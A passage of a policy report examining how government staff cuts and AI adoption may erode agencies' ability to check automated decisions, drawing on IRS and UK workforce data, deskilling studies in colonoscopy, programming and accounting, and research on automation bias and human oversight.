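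The Biden administration began recruiting AI specialists in late 2023. Many were still on probation in early 2025, which made them easier to dismiss, and nobody has established how many left. Between the start of 2025 and spring 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. It also created the US Tech Force, which brings in people from industry and elsewhere for two years. They may know more about current AI than career staff, but two years is a short time to learn an agency's rules and systems. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (October 2026) called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately.

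### The 2025 cuts at the IRS

The IRS lost 31,273 employees, about 30 percent of its workforce, between January 2025 and January 2026, according to the *Snapshot Report* (2026) from TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS. TIGTA attributes the reduction to the president's orders to shrink the federal workforce. More than 21,000 of those who left had accepted offers to resign but stay on the payroll for several months. AI had not taken over their work before they left, but by October 2026 the agency's chief was promoting an "AI-first IRS" as a way to get more out of the remaining staff.

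The departures included about a third of the revenue agents, who audit taxpayers, and nearly a third of the tax examiners, who review returns. These are the people most able to tell whether a tax decision is right. The agency lost 40 percent of its employees aged 55 or over and 43 percent of those under 25, so many veterans left along with some of their likely successors. About 46 percent of its senior executives left too.

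The IRS soon tried to get back some of the employees who had resigned. The Tax Adviser's *IRS seeks to fill ‘critical vacancies’ as workforce declines 25%* quotes an email inviting people to withdraw their resignations because of a potential gap in "mission critical expertise." By January 2026 the agency had offered 1,262 people the chance to return, and 422 had accepted. It had also filled 2,287 jobs serving taxpayers, 590 of them with existing employees. All but 49 of those jobs were for contact representatives, who mostly answer taxpayers' calls, and the rest were for tax examiners.

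Some evidence suggests that the staff losses slowed service to the public. According to MeriTalk, GAO found that the IRS processed paper returns more slowly after the 2025 filing season, when most of the departing staff left. TIGTA found large increases in the backlogs of amended returns and letters from taxpayers. These findings do not show whether the IRS now makes more mistakes, and a major new tax law that added to its work at the same time may have contributed to the delays. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an IRS official who represents taxpayers, had warned in 2025 that the agency was cutting staff without better technology in place, according to The Trusted Professional.

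The Social Security Administration announced in February 2025 that it would cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. The Washington Post reported that April that DOGE officials had ordered a 50 percent cut to the technology division responsible for the agency's website. The order doesn't show how many people who understood the benefit programs actually left. In the 1980s, the agency also cut staff before its new systems were ready, but it made those cuts over six years.

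AI spread at the Food and Drug Administration while the agency was losing expertise. By March 2026, 70 percent of the agency had access to a generative AI tool called Elsa, according to MedCity News (2026). Fakhouri, a speaker at the panel discussion it covered, said that regulators need experienced staff to introduce AI safely "because they've seen it all," and described losses from the agency's drug and medical policy offices. Technology officials who lost their jobs at the agency in April 2025 told FedScoop that the cuts had put its computer systems at risk. They had spent the preceding months giving the administration information on which systems were critical.

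### Britain's digital center

Britain has been trying for fifteen years to rebuild some of the expertise its departments had handed to contractors. The Government Digital Service (GDS) opened in the Cabinet Office in 2011 to improve online services across government. *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026) credits it with saving nearly £4 billion in four years. GDS lost influence after its first leaders left in 2015. Departments also resisted outsiders who wanted to change how they worked, and several shared systems became expensive failures.

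A new Labour government moved GDS to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and combined it with other digital teams, according to the journalist Sam Trendall. In January 2025, the government's *State of Digital Government Review* found that about half of the digital and data jobs departments advertised in 2024 had gone unfilled. Limits on pay and staff numbers had led departments to hire contractors, who cost about three times as much as permanent employees.

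The review is better known for its estimate that digital technology could save the public sector £45 billion a year. Computer Weekly's *Government needs to fix tech staff hiring process says Whitehalls AI boss* reports that the prime minister promised these savings if the government got digital services right. The figure describes what the government might save after extensive changes, and experts who discussed the plan with a parliamentary committee said the government lacked technical staff.

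In April 2025 only 5.5 percent of civil servants had digital expertise, according to a letter from a House of Commons committee, and the Government Digital Service was working toward 10 percent. Emran Mian, the top official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, wrote in May 2026 that replacing contractors with in-house staff might require exempting some recruits from headcount limits (reproduced in Beyond The Vote, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, 2026). A limit on employees can leave a department paying more for contractors and learning less from the work.

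The leadership has also kept changing. *Government scraps cross-department chief digital officer role* (Trendall, 2025) reported that the government abolished the post of chief digital officer in December 2025 and gave most of its duties to Mian's position. On July 14, 2026, Mian (2026) told a parliamentary committee about a coordinated program to strengthen digital and AI skills. Eight days later the government announced it was breaking up his department. The official *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) says technology is part of every industry and public service, so its functions belong where they can have the most direct effect. The Institute for Government, a think tank, objected that the new minister for AI would work across two departments while GDS moved to a third.

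### Job cuts at the Department for Business and Trade

The British government aims to reduce running costs by 15 percent by the end of the decade. It has no official target for job cuts, though the chancellor has suggested that the savings could remove 10,000 posts. Not all of these plans depend on AI. The Cabinet Office, for instance, had roughly trebled in size since the 2016 Brexit referendum when it decided to cut 2,100 roles, according to the BBC's *Cabinet Office to shed 2,100 civil servant roles*.

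AI plays a larger part in the plans of the Department for Business and Trade, which helps companies export. The department intended to cut its staff from 8,000 to 6,500, removing 900 jobs in Britain and 600 overseas. HW Chamber's *DBT changes to DBIST and reducing numbers*, from a local chamber of commerce, links the cuts to a shift to digital and AI-enabled services. The PCS union accused the department of gambling on AI without explaining how it would replace staff who introduce businesses to buyers or negotiate with foreign governments.

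The timing supports part of the unions' complaint, although they oppose the cuts and have an interest in making the plan sound reckless. By September 2025 the department had set a target of a 20 percent cut by April 2027, according to a union letter described by Prospect (2025). In November 2025 a minister said that reductions in the export teams would continue throughout 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Business and Trade*, 2025). The department launched the Ask DBT tool and specialist AI training only in July 2026, according to Ingham's *Whitehall's AI playbook* (2026). It had therefore chosen the number of jobs to cut at least ten months before the launch, and could not have based that number on the tool's performance in everyday use.

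That same month the department absorbed parts of DSIT, so its later staff totals will mix the effects of the cuts and the merger.

### Who was asked

Civil servants have had little say in how their departments use AI, judging by a survey Otto and Donaghy conducted for the Fabian Society, a think tank affiliated with the Labour Party. They surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA union in August and September 2025. Only 29 percent said anyone had consulted them about AI at work, while 66 percent wanted to be more involved in how their department adopted it. About 63 percent had used AI themselves, and 62 percent thought it would improve their department's service to the public.

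The FDA, which represents managers and professionals, supported the research, though the report was editorially independent. Of the respondents whose grade was recorded, 77 percent were in the senior civil service or the two grades just below it. The survey therefore provides little evidence about clerks and call center staff. About 290,000 people, more than half the civil service, work in operational jobs, according to Wired-Gov's *Upskill civil servants so they can effectively use artificial intelligence* (2025). If departments seldom consulted their managers, they may have consulted these staff even less, but the survey is not enough to confirm it.

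Otto and Donaghy argue that a department should pay for automation and staff at the same time, and cut costs only after the new system is stable. If it cuts first, the remaining employees spend all their time keeping services going and have none left to improve them. The evidence they give is mostly survey comments and earlier research, but the Social Security cuts of the 1980s and Denmark's debt collection system fit the argument.

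### Australia brings work back

Australia, by contrast, has been moving work from contractors to public employees. The department that ran Robodebt had used labor hire workers because the government did not want more permanent staff. The Labor government elected in 2022 abolished the general cap on public service numbers. An official audit then found that agencies had spent A$20.8 billion in 2021–22 on the equivalent of nearly 54,000 full-time outside workers. In October 2023 the government told agencies that their own employees should normally do their core work, and it has converted several thousand contracted roles into public service jobs.

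Before the royal commission on Robodebt began, Labor had already promised to reduce outsourcing, so the scandal was not the only reason for the policy. The policy alone would not have prevented Robodebt, because permanent employees had warned that the debts were unlawful and senior officials ignored them. Bringing work back in-house may help an agency retain what its staff learn, but nobody has yet shown that Australian agencies now find and correct more of their errors.

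### Two offices in Brasília

*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) is one of the few studies to measure an office's work before and after it adopted generative AI. It covers two internal control offices in the government of Brazil's Federal District. One handles disciplinary cases in the health department, and the other reviews contracts and spending in the economic development department. Staff took a 20-hour course on how the models work, how to prompt them, and how to protect personal data. They used free versions of commercial chatbots to help draft documents, and people reviewed every draft before the office issued it.

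In the health office, the average time to process a case fell 18 percent, from 17.9 days in 2023 to 14.7 in 2024. In the other office, it fell from 34 days in 2024 to 17 in 2025, while cases rose from 256 to 336 and technical reports from 66 to 122.

Each comparison covers one office over two years and includes no similar office that went without the training. Gomes developed the method, taught the course, managed both units and signed the report that supplied the health office's results. He acknowledges that new management and reorganized workflows were introduced at the same time as AI, and that he cannot separate their effects.

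Gomes's own figures suggest further caution. The health office processed 10 percent fewer cases in the second year, which could have shortened the wait even without AI. The other office produced 10.2 technical reports a month in 2025, up 85 percent from 5.5 in 2024, but 2024 was a poor year, and the increase over the 6.8 a month in 2023 was only 50 percent. He also treats steady output per case as evidence that quality did not suffer, but a count of documents cannot show whether they were correct. The health office reported no problems with AI, but nobody independently rechecked a sample of its decisions.

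The study shows that offices can adopt AI without removing the people who check its work. In the second office, a document's writer, a supervisor and the official who signed it all had to review it. The gains in speed are plausible, but it is uncertain how much of them came from AI.

### The case for moving quickly

Delay also does harm. In 2020, states that still ran unemployment benefits on COBOL systems paid more claims late than other states did. An agency that studies AI for five years leaves people waiting. Eric Ueland, the OMB official who described the spread of chatbots, said that slow purchasing and security checks often leave agencies with outdated technology. He expects AI to free employees for questions that need a person. Brookings notes that a pilot started today may be obsolete before an agency can expand it.

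British ministers have similar reasons for impatience. By the time Labour took office in 2024, 76 percent of the public thought services had got worse over the previous five years. A study led by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, estimated that saving one minute on each complex government transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of work every year. In October 2026 the AI minister ordered changes to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*). If staff are unsure whether they may use a tool, some will avoid it when it would help and others will use it on personal devices, where their department cannot supervise them. Respondents to the Fabian survey described both problems.

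In the Canadian province of Alberta, a small in-house team used AI to replace two old systems that tracked 4,000 government buildings. The work took ten months and cost $2.64 million, whereas buying a replacement for just one of the systems would have taken four years and cost $54 million, according to Public Digital (2026), a consultancy that promotes this way of working. The higher figure is a supplier's quotation rather than the cost of a finished project, and the cost of maintaining the new systems is not yet known. Still, the difference is very large, and the province has employees who understand what they built. Alberta's example supports moving quickly with in-house engineers, but that is harder for a government that has just let many of them go.

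A government can also adopt AI without planning large staff cuts. John-Paul Marks, the head of Britain's tax department, told members of Parliament in January 2026 that he expected the department to be "broadly the same size in 2030 as we are today" (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC perm sec says AI adoption won't reduce staff numbers*). He expects AI to assist officials instead of replacing them, although a later budget could change his staffing forecast.

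### Compared with the rules of the 1960s

The Treasury and the IRS had tried to give clerks early notice, retrain them, remove jobs in stages and keep experienced people until the new system worked. The table compares what they planned or did with two recent staff reductions.

| | US Treasury, IRS and GAO, 1955–1962 | IRS, 2025–2026 | UK Department for Business and Trade, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
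| Notice | Treasury announced six office closures 10 to 13 months ahead | 7,315 newer employees received termination notices in February and March 2025 | Staff target known by September 2025, for April 2027 |
| Retraining | Before, during and after a move to a new job | 1,173 employees temporarily assigned to taxpayer services | AI training alongside a new tool in July 2026 |
| Phasing | Districts to lose half of the affected work over three years, as new centers took it over | 30% of staff left in a year, with new systems unfinished | Cuts spread over 2026 |
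| Retained reviewers | 70 GAO staff still finishing the old reconciliation after a year of the new one | About a third of revenue agents and tax examiners left | 38% cut planned in the group that supports major industries |

The British department compares fairly well on advance notice, since its staff knew the overall target more than a year and a half before the deadline, though not necessarily whose jobs would go. The IRS's newer employees had almost no warning, although courts later intervened and 2,835 of them had returned to work by January 2026. The resignation offers gave other employees months of pay, but many spent that time on leave and could not finish cases or train successors.

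The purpose of retraining has changed. In the 1960s the IRS taught clerks skills for other jobs because their old work was disappearing. The British department's course prepares staff to use AI, which may help those who stay but does not find other jobs for those who leave. In late 2025 the IRS sent layoff notices to 274 people in its training division, though court orders canceled them. *Can technology improve people’s experience of organisational change?* (2026), a British government blog post, describes a modern version of the old practice of matching people to vacancies. It discusses using technology to allocate staff during a large restructuring, in the hope of making the process more transparent and consistent. A month earlier, Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026), a comment article on the trade department's changes, had argued that reform has to involve staff.

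The largest difference is the timing of job cuts. Under the 1960s plan, a district lost jobs as a service center took over its work. The recent cuts followed political or budget deadlines, and managers then had to find a way to do the work with fewer people. The earlier agencies had an easier task because growing workloads created vacancies and nobody had ordered them to shrink. They at times fell short of their own standards, as when the Treasury closed offices with few qualified staff left, but they had a reason to keep people who knew the old procedures until they had tested the new ones.

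In February 2026 the IRS assigned 1,173 employees to taxpayer services for 120 days against their will, to cover shortages left by staff departures, and it later extended most of the assignments. More than half of these employees came from grades 13 to 15, which include many supervisors and technical specialists, while contact representatives are usually in grades 5 to 9. In the 1960s the agency lent staff to other units because their old work was ending, but the specialists it sent to answer telephones in 2026 still had other work to do.

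## Whether using AI weakens the people who check it

An agency that keeps all its experienced staff could still lose its ability to check cases if working with AI makes those staff worse at checking. Suppose three officials at a benefit agency approve claims that an AI system has assessed. Maria assessed claims by hand for fifteen years, but she hasn't done so for the last five and has forgotten how to treat irregular income. Tom joined after the system arrived and never learned to assess claims himself. Ana could still do the calculation, but the system is nearly always right, so she glances at its answer and approves it. If the system gets a claim with irregular income wrong, all three will let it through.

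Their manager could tell them apart by giving each a claim that the system hadn't assessed. Ana would get it right and the others would not, though Maria would probably relearn the method faster than Tom could learn it. Maria needs regular practice, and Tom needs to learn the work before he relies on the system. More practice would do little for Ana. She needs enough time to check each claim properly, and perhaps a rule that she write down her own answer before she sees the computer's.

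The three problems would probably also develop at different speeds. Ana's could begin within weeks, while Maria's could develop over several years. Tom's would matter most once people like Maria had retired and he was the senior official.

### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced the software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they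 found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients examined without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. They probably looked less carefully, as Ana did. They are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like, especially as they kept working without AI on other days. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that the doctors became less focused and less motivated. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support.

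But other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists, performing nearly twice as many diagnostic examinations as before. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The largest drops came at the two centers that had found the most adenomas beforehand, which could partly be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

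On days when the software was running, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 22.4 percent without it in the same months and 28.4 percent before they had any AI. A government office that introduced AI and only then compared assisted cases with unassisted ones could mistake a similar result for an improvement, because it would have no earlier rate for comparison.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterward. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with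 AI, then fell to 36.3 percent afterward. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate after AI was not significantly different from their rate before it.

Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop using the software. That would be more reassuring for a hospital that plans to remove it than for an agency that intends to use AI permanently.

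The Norwegian result is also uncertain. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 percent to roughly 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors gained an average of 17 months' practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. One of them performed only 14 examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on how clinicians perform without AI after using it.

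### Programmers learning a new tool

People who learn a job with AI available face Tom's problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with or without an AI chatbot. Most had at least four years' experience, but none had used the programming library (a collection of ready-made code) that the tasks required. The chatbot could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz on the library without AI.

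The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin give it as 17 percent. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but all of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, or working out why code fails, a skill that people who check AI's work need more than most people do. During the tasks, participants without AI had run into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and had to solve them on their own.

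Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the chatbot.

| How participants used the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
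| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These figures imply an average score of about 51 percent for people with AI, and therefore about 66 percent for people without it. The twelve who asked for explanations or asked about concepts averaged 69 percent, so they learned about as much as people without AI. They also took about as long as the 23 minutes that people without AI averaged. Offices usually buy AI to save time, but this careful use saved almost none. The four who had the chatbot write everything finished three and a half minutes faster than people without AI but scored about 27 points lower.

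The participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked good questions may have been more curious or able to begin with. The groups were very small, and the experiment lasted about an hour. Programmers who needed the library for their jobs would have had more reason and more chances to learn it. The chatbot, GPT-4o, is also old by the standards of late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with newer agents that write whole programs, because users have even less reason to think about the code.

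*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar pattern over a longer period. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practice and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that AI was replacing their practice tended to improve more slowly. This was not true of users who had reached elite student contests, perhaps because those contests, which prohibit AI, select people who use it to add to their practice. But the study inferred AI use from practice records, and someone who is losing interest might both practice less and let AI do more.

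*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) links incomplete checking of AI-written code to a weaker understanding of it among professional developers. Senior developers were not reliably better at working with AI. Shared team conventions gave developers another way to understand code they had not written, much as a standard procedure can help an official follow a colleague's file.

### When AI help builds skill

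Some learners lose nothing by using AI. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) describes an experiment in which some beginners had an AI code generator during training. Those with the generator completed more of the coding tasks and made fewer errors while they had it. When they later worked without it, they did as well as the others. A week later they did slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance. After each training task in which they could use AI to write code, they also had to modify code by hand, so they kept practicing.

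*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally. The study used existing records of only six doctors, so differences between them could explain the result. Colonoscopy trainees also have some advantages over someone who asks a chatbot for a finished answer. The software marks a spot, but the trainee still has to examine it and decide what to do, and a laboratory later identifies what the trainee removed.

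Better results with AI do not show that people have become more skilled. A Danish trial with 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found adenomas in 59.1 percent of patients with AI and 46.6 percent without. That benefits patients, but the trial did not test whether the doctors would do better or worse without the software afterward. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI improves performance on the task at hand while leaving people's unaided ability the same or lower, depending on how they use it. The paper also cautions that nobody has yet shown that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Employers can easily count how often staff use AI, but those counts do not measure what staff could do without it.

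The more successful learners had to do part of the work themselves or make sure they understood what AI had done. Software can encourage this. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking made them hand over less of it to AI.

### An accounting firm gives up its software

A Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees used specialized software to manage its fixed assets, such as equipment that loses value over several years. The software calculated the depreciation and produced the reports. In 2015, after using it for more than a decade, the company replaced it with a general accounting system that did not automate this work. The accountants then had to do the calculations themselves, usually in a spreadsheet. They struggled because they had lost some of the expertise they needed while the software was doing the work.

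*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) draws on 18 interviews from 2016 and 2017. It distinguishes between knowing what a procedure is for and knowing how to carry it out. An accountant may be able to explain what it means to write off a machine but not remember the steps, and would probably still sound fully competent in a meeting with a manager.

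*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the case, describes how the loss of skill reinforced itself. As accountants relied more on the software, they paid less attention to what it did, made less effort to maintain their own skills and checked its results less closely, all of which made them more dependent on it. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things." Neither the staff nor their managers necessarily noticed the loss, because the reports kept coming out.

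Of these cases, this one is closest to what could happen in a government office. The accountants applied detailed rules to individual items, as tax and benefit officials do. They remained legally responsible for the tax reports, and serious misconduct could lead to higher taxes for the company or even prison for the accountant. The software supplier also gave advice, so the company could get expert help without developing its own expertise. The people who lost skills had done the job themselves, so an agency cannot prevent such a loss just by avoiding layoffs.

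iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, based on an interview with Rinta-Kahila, reports that the problem caused major difficulties for clients. Still, this was one company, and nobody had tested the accountants before they began using the software. In the first round of 13 interviews, only two people worked directly on fixed assets. Some of the trouble must also have come from the extra manual work and the unfamiliar new system, which would have slowed even an expert accountant. The software was conventional accounting automation, too, not a chatbot.

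Other studies of office software have found less harm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite one in which a company-wide business system did not reduce employees' skills, and another in which staff knew less about their task but more about the system they used for it. Knowing the system is part of oversight, but an official who knows the benefits software well may still be unable to tell that a payment is wrong.

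*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that an organization that stops using AI software may not recover the skills its staff had before. By then it may lack skilled people, have lost its unwritten knowledge and have staff who no longer trust their own judgment. The paper is conceptual and adds no new measurements. Organizations have little reason to publicize what their staff can no longer do, and the paper notes that people outside Amazon know little about what happened to its recruiters' judgment after the company abandoned an AI hiring tool.

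### Do officials follow bad advice?

Most of the research on officials concerns Ana's problem. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands on automation bias. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and a warning sign that it might be mistaken. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert in any of the three experiments.

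The experiments compared two sources of advice, so people who trusted both too much would have produced the same result. The findings therefore don't show that officials reliably reject bad advice. The participants also made hypothetical decisions. An official who has seen a system get the last 500 cases right may be much less suspicious of its next answer.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a social group. Participants in the second experiment did, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, but the civil servants did not. The civil servants took part soon after the scandal over wrongly reclaimed childcare benefits, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to watch for a particular kind of error, although the experiment could not show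 how long their caution would last.

In another Dutch experiment published that year, Friso Selten and colleagues gave police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers were more likely to trust and follow a recommendation that matched their own professional judgment, and explaining how the system had reached it did not increase their trust. This is reassuring when the officer is right and the computer is wrong, but if both make the same mistake, the officer will take the computer's answer as confirmation. The check also depends on officers having sound judgment of their own, which someone like Tom might never develop.

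With AI agents, the reviewer may have to approve many steps for each case. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue," in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying attention to them. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. People are also more likely to agree with a computer's decision if they see it before forming their own view, so the order in which an office presents information could affect how many errors its staff catch.

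### Can a human reviewer give false assurance?

Ben Green argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can make government algorithms more dangerous. He examined 41 policies that called for it and found two problems. People usually cannot do what the policies ask, such as recognizing and correcting an algorithm's errors. Because the policies assume that they can, requiring human review also makes it easier for an agency to justify an algorithm it should not use at all. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who approved the decision instead of the people who chose the system.

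Green wanted agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it was suitable for the decision, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight worked. The public would then have a chance to review the plan. This goes further than the US rules for high-impact AI, because an agency would have to show that its reviewers catch errors. It could test this by slipping cases with known mistakes into their work and counting how many they found.

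One reply is that Green's evidence describes bad oversight, which agencies could improve. In 2024 Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued that an effective overseer needs the power to change what the system does, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. Many reviewers lack the first two because of how their agency has set up the job. A Robodebt reviewer could not stop the system from averaging incomes, however carefully they read the file.

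To improve review, Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that developers build in pauses that make users think, and that employers rotate staff, teach them to recognize fatigue and keep up their knowledge of the subject. These measures are plausible, but they take time, and a manager under pressure to cut costs may drop them first. That risk strengthens Green's case for asking agencies to prove that their oversight works before they rely on it.

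A second reply is that imperfect review may still be much better than none. In Michigan, fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong far more often than a later group of findings in which employees had apparently played some part, although about half of those were wrong too. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how many errors the employees prevented. Green could also respond that the agency should not have been issuing fraud findings that were wrong half the time, with or without a human reviewer.

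### What carries over to government offices

The accounting case is the most relevant, at least to work such as calculating a tax bill or a pension. If a program does these calculations for ten years, the officials responsible may be unable to do them when it fails. The case is less relevant to deciding whether a claimant is telling the truth, which depends on interviewing people and weighing evidence.

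The programming experiment is most relevant when the rules change. Tax examiners have to learn new provisions almost every year, as the programmers had to learn a new library. If AI answers their questions about a provision from the first day, they may never work through enough cases to notice when the AI is wrong. But examiners also learn from colleagues and appeals over months, so their knowledge would not necessarily fall by the same 15 points.

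The size of the Polish effect does not apply directly to government officials either. A doctor has to spot an adenoma as it passes across a screen, while an official has more time. But the Polish doctors still did about half of their examinations without AI, and laboratory results showed them what they had removed. An official might use AI on every case and get much less feedback. The Polish study does suggest that checking can get worse within months, while all the trained staff are still there. If so, agencies would need to address oversight before their experienced staff retire.

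An agency could test whether its staff are getting worse at deciding cases themselves by giving them a set to decide without AI each year. It would have to run the first test before introducing the system, since otherwise it would have no earlier results to compare.

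## How far the computers of the 1960s resemble AI now

The computers that agencies bought in the 1950s and 1960s followed instructions that people had written. If a tax program allowed too much for each dependent, a programmer could find the faulty instruction and change it. This could take months in old assembly code, but the cause of the error was in the code.

Developers train an AI model by running it on a huge number of examples and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its answers are good enough. Suppose a tax agency uses a model to read letters from people who filed late and judge whether they had a reasonable excuse, and the model turns down too many people who were caring for a sick relative. Nobody wrote a rule about carers, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Staff can add an instruction in plain English and test it on a few hundred letters, but they may then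 find that the model accepts any weak excuse that mentions an illness.

Agencies slowly lost their knowledge of the old programs as the people who wrote them left. An agency that adopts a trained model starts without that knowledge, and even the supplier has only part of it. The resulting problems could therefore begin immediately instead of decades later.

On the other hand, few clerks in 1965 could read the programs either. A claims officer today, though, can type an invented case into a chatbot, change one fact and see whether the answer changes. So people who know the rules but cannot program can test the system themselves, which was much harder when a test meant punching cards and waiting for a run.

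AI also takes over work that requires judgment. The early computers left most of that work to people, so tax examiners got more practice at it. When AI drafts decisions, staff lose the practice that makes them able to check one. Clerks displaced in the 1960s could also move to work that computers could not do, and AI may leave less of that work. For both reasons, the early record probably understates the current risk to case checking.

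Agencies in the 1960s rented machines but trained their own employees to program them, whereas most of the leading AI models belong to suppliers, who decide when to replace them. The research group Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. A reviewer who has learned one version's typical mistakes may have to start again with the next, although the new version may also fix errors that nobody at the agency had noticed. An agency can avoid unwanted changes by running a downloadable model on its own computers, but it then needs staff to maintain it. The Inland Revenue's 1994 contract with EDS is a closer precedent for most AI purchases than the IRS master file is.

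### AI in place of the missing experts

The history would be a poor guide if AI could do the work of the experts an agency has lost, and AI can already do some of that work. In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, from one programming language to another. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that they converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote on the project's blog (Bun, 2026) that until very recently a project like his could not change languages once it had chosen one.

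GitHub, which hosts software projects, used AI agents to rewrite the software behind its coding assistant. The new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. One engineer, Stephen Toub, led most of the work with support from a team. He estimated that the AI usage cost about $120,000, that he spent three weeks of his own time, and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents.

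That is about 15 cents a line. The Bun rewrite cost $165,000 in AI usage, or about 31 cents a line. At those prices, translating the 8.6 million lines in Wisconsin's unemployment system would cost between $1.3 million and $2.7 million. The modernization contract is worth up to $16.5 million, but it covers much more than translation, and old business code may be harder to translate than Bun's. Even so, the price of rewriting code has fallen so far that past failures like the IRS's are weak evidence about what the next attempt will cost.

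A benefit agency's millions of old cases also make rewriting safer, because the agency can run the old and new programs on the same claims and investigate every difference. Engineer's Codex similarly argues that rewrites in general suit AI agents because the old program shows what the new one should do. But agents tend to miss the old program's hidden behavior. If no test case includes a payment that arrives on the same day as a change of address, the two programs could treat it differently without anyone noticing.

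A perfect translation of an old program would also preserve its mistakes. An AI system can find a forgotten instruction, such as one that cancels late penalties in a district that flooded in 1975, explain what it does and trace what depends on it. That work might have taken a programmer weeks. But the system cannot work out why the instruction was added if nobody recorded the reason, and somebody with authority still has to decide whether people in that district should pay late penalties.

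Rewriting the code does not mean that staff understand it, either. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that no human read all 800,000 lines, although Toub's colleagues reviewed the work. GitHub moved one component at a time and released 135 versions along the way, so engineers could find problems in small pieces. An agency that did the same would have a program in a modern language and could more easily hire people to work on it, but they would still have to learn the program.

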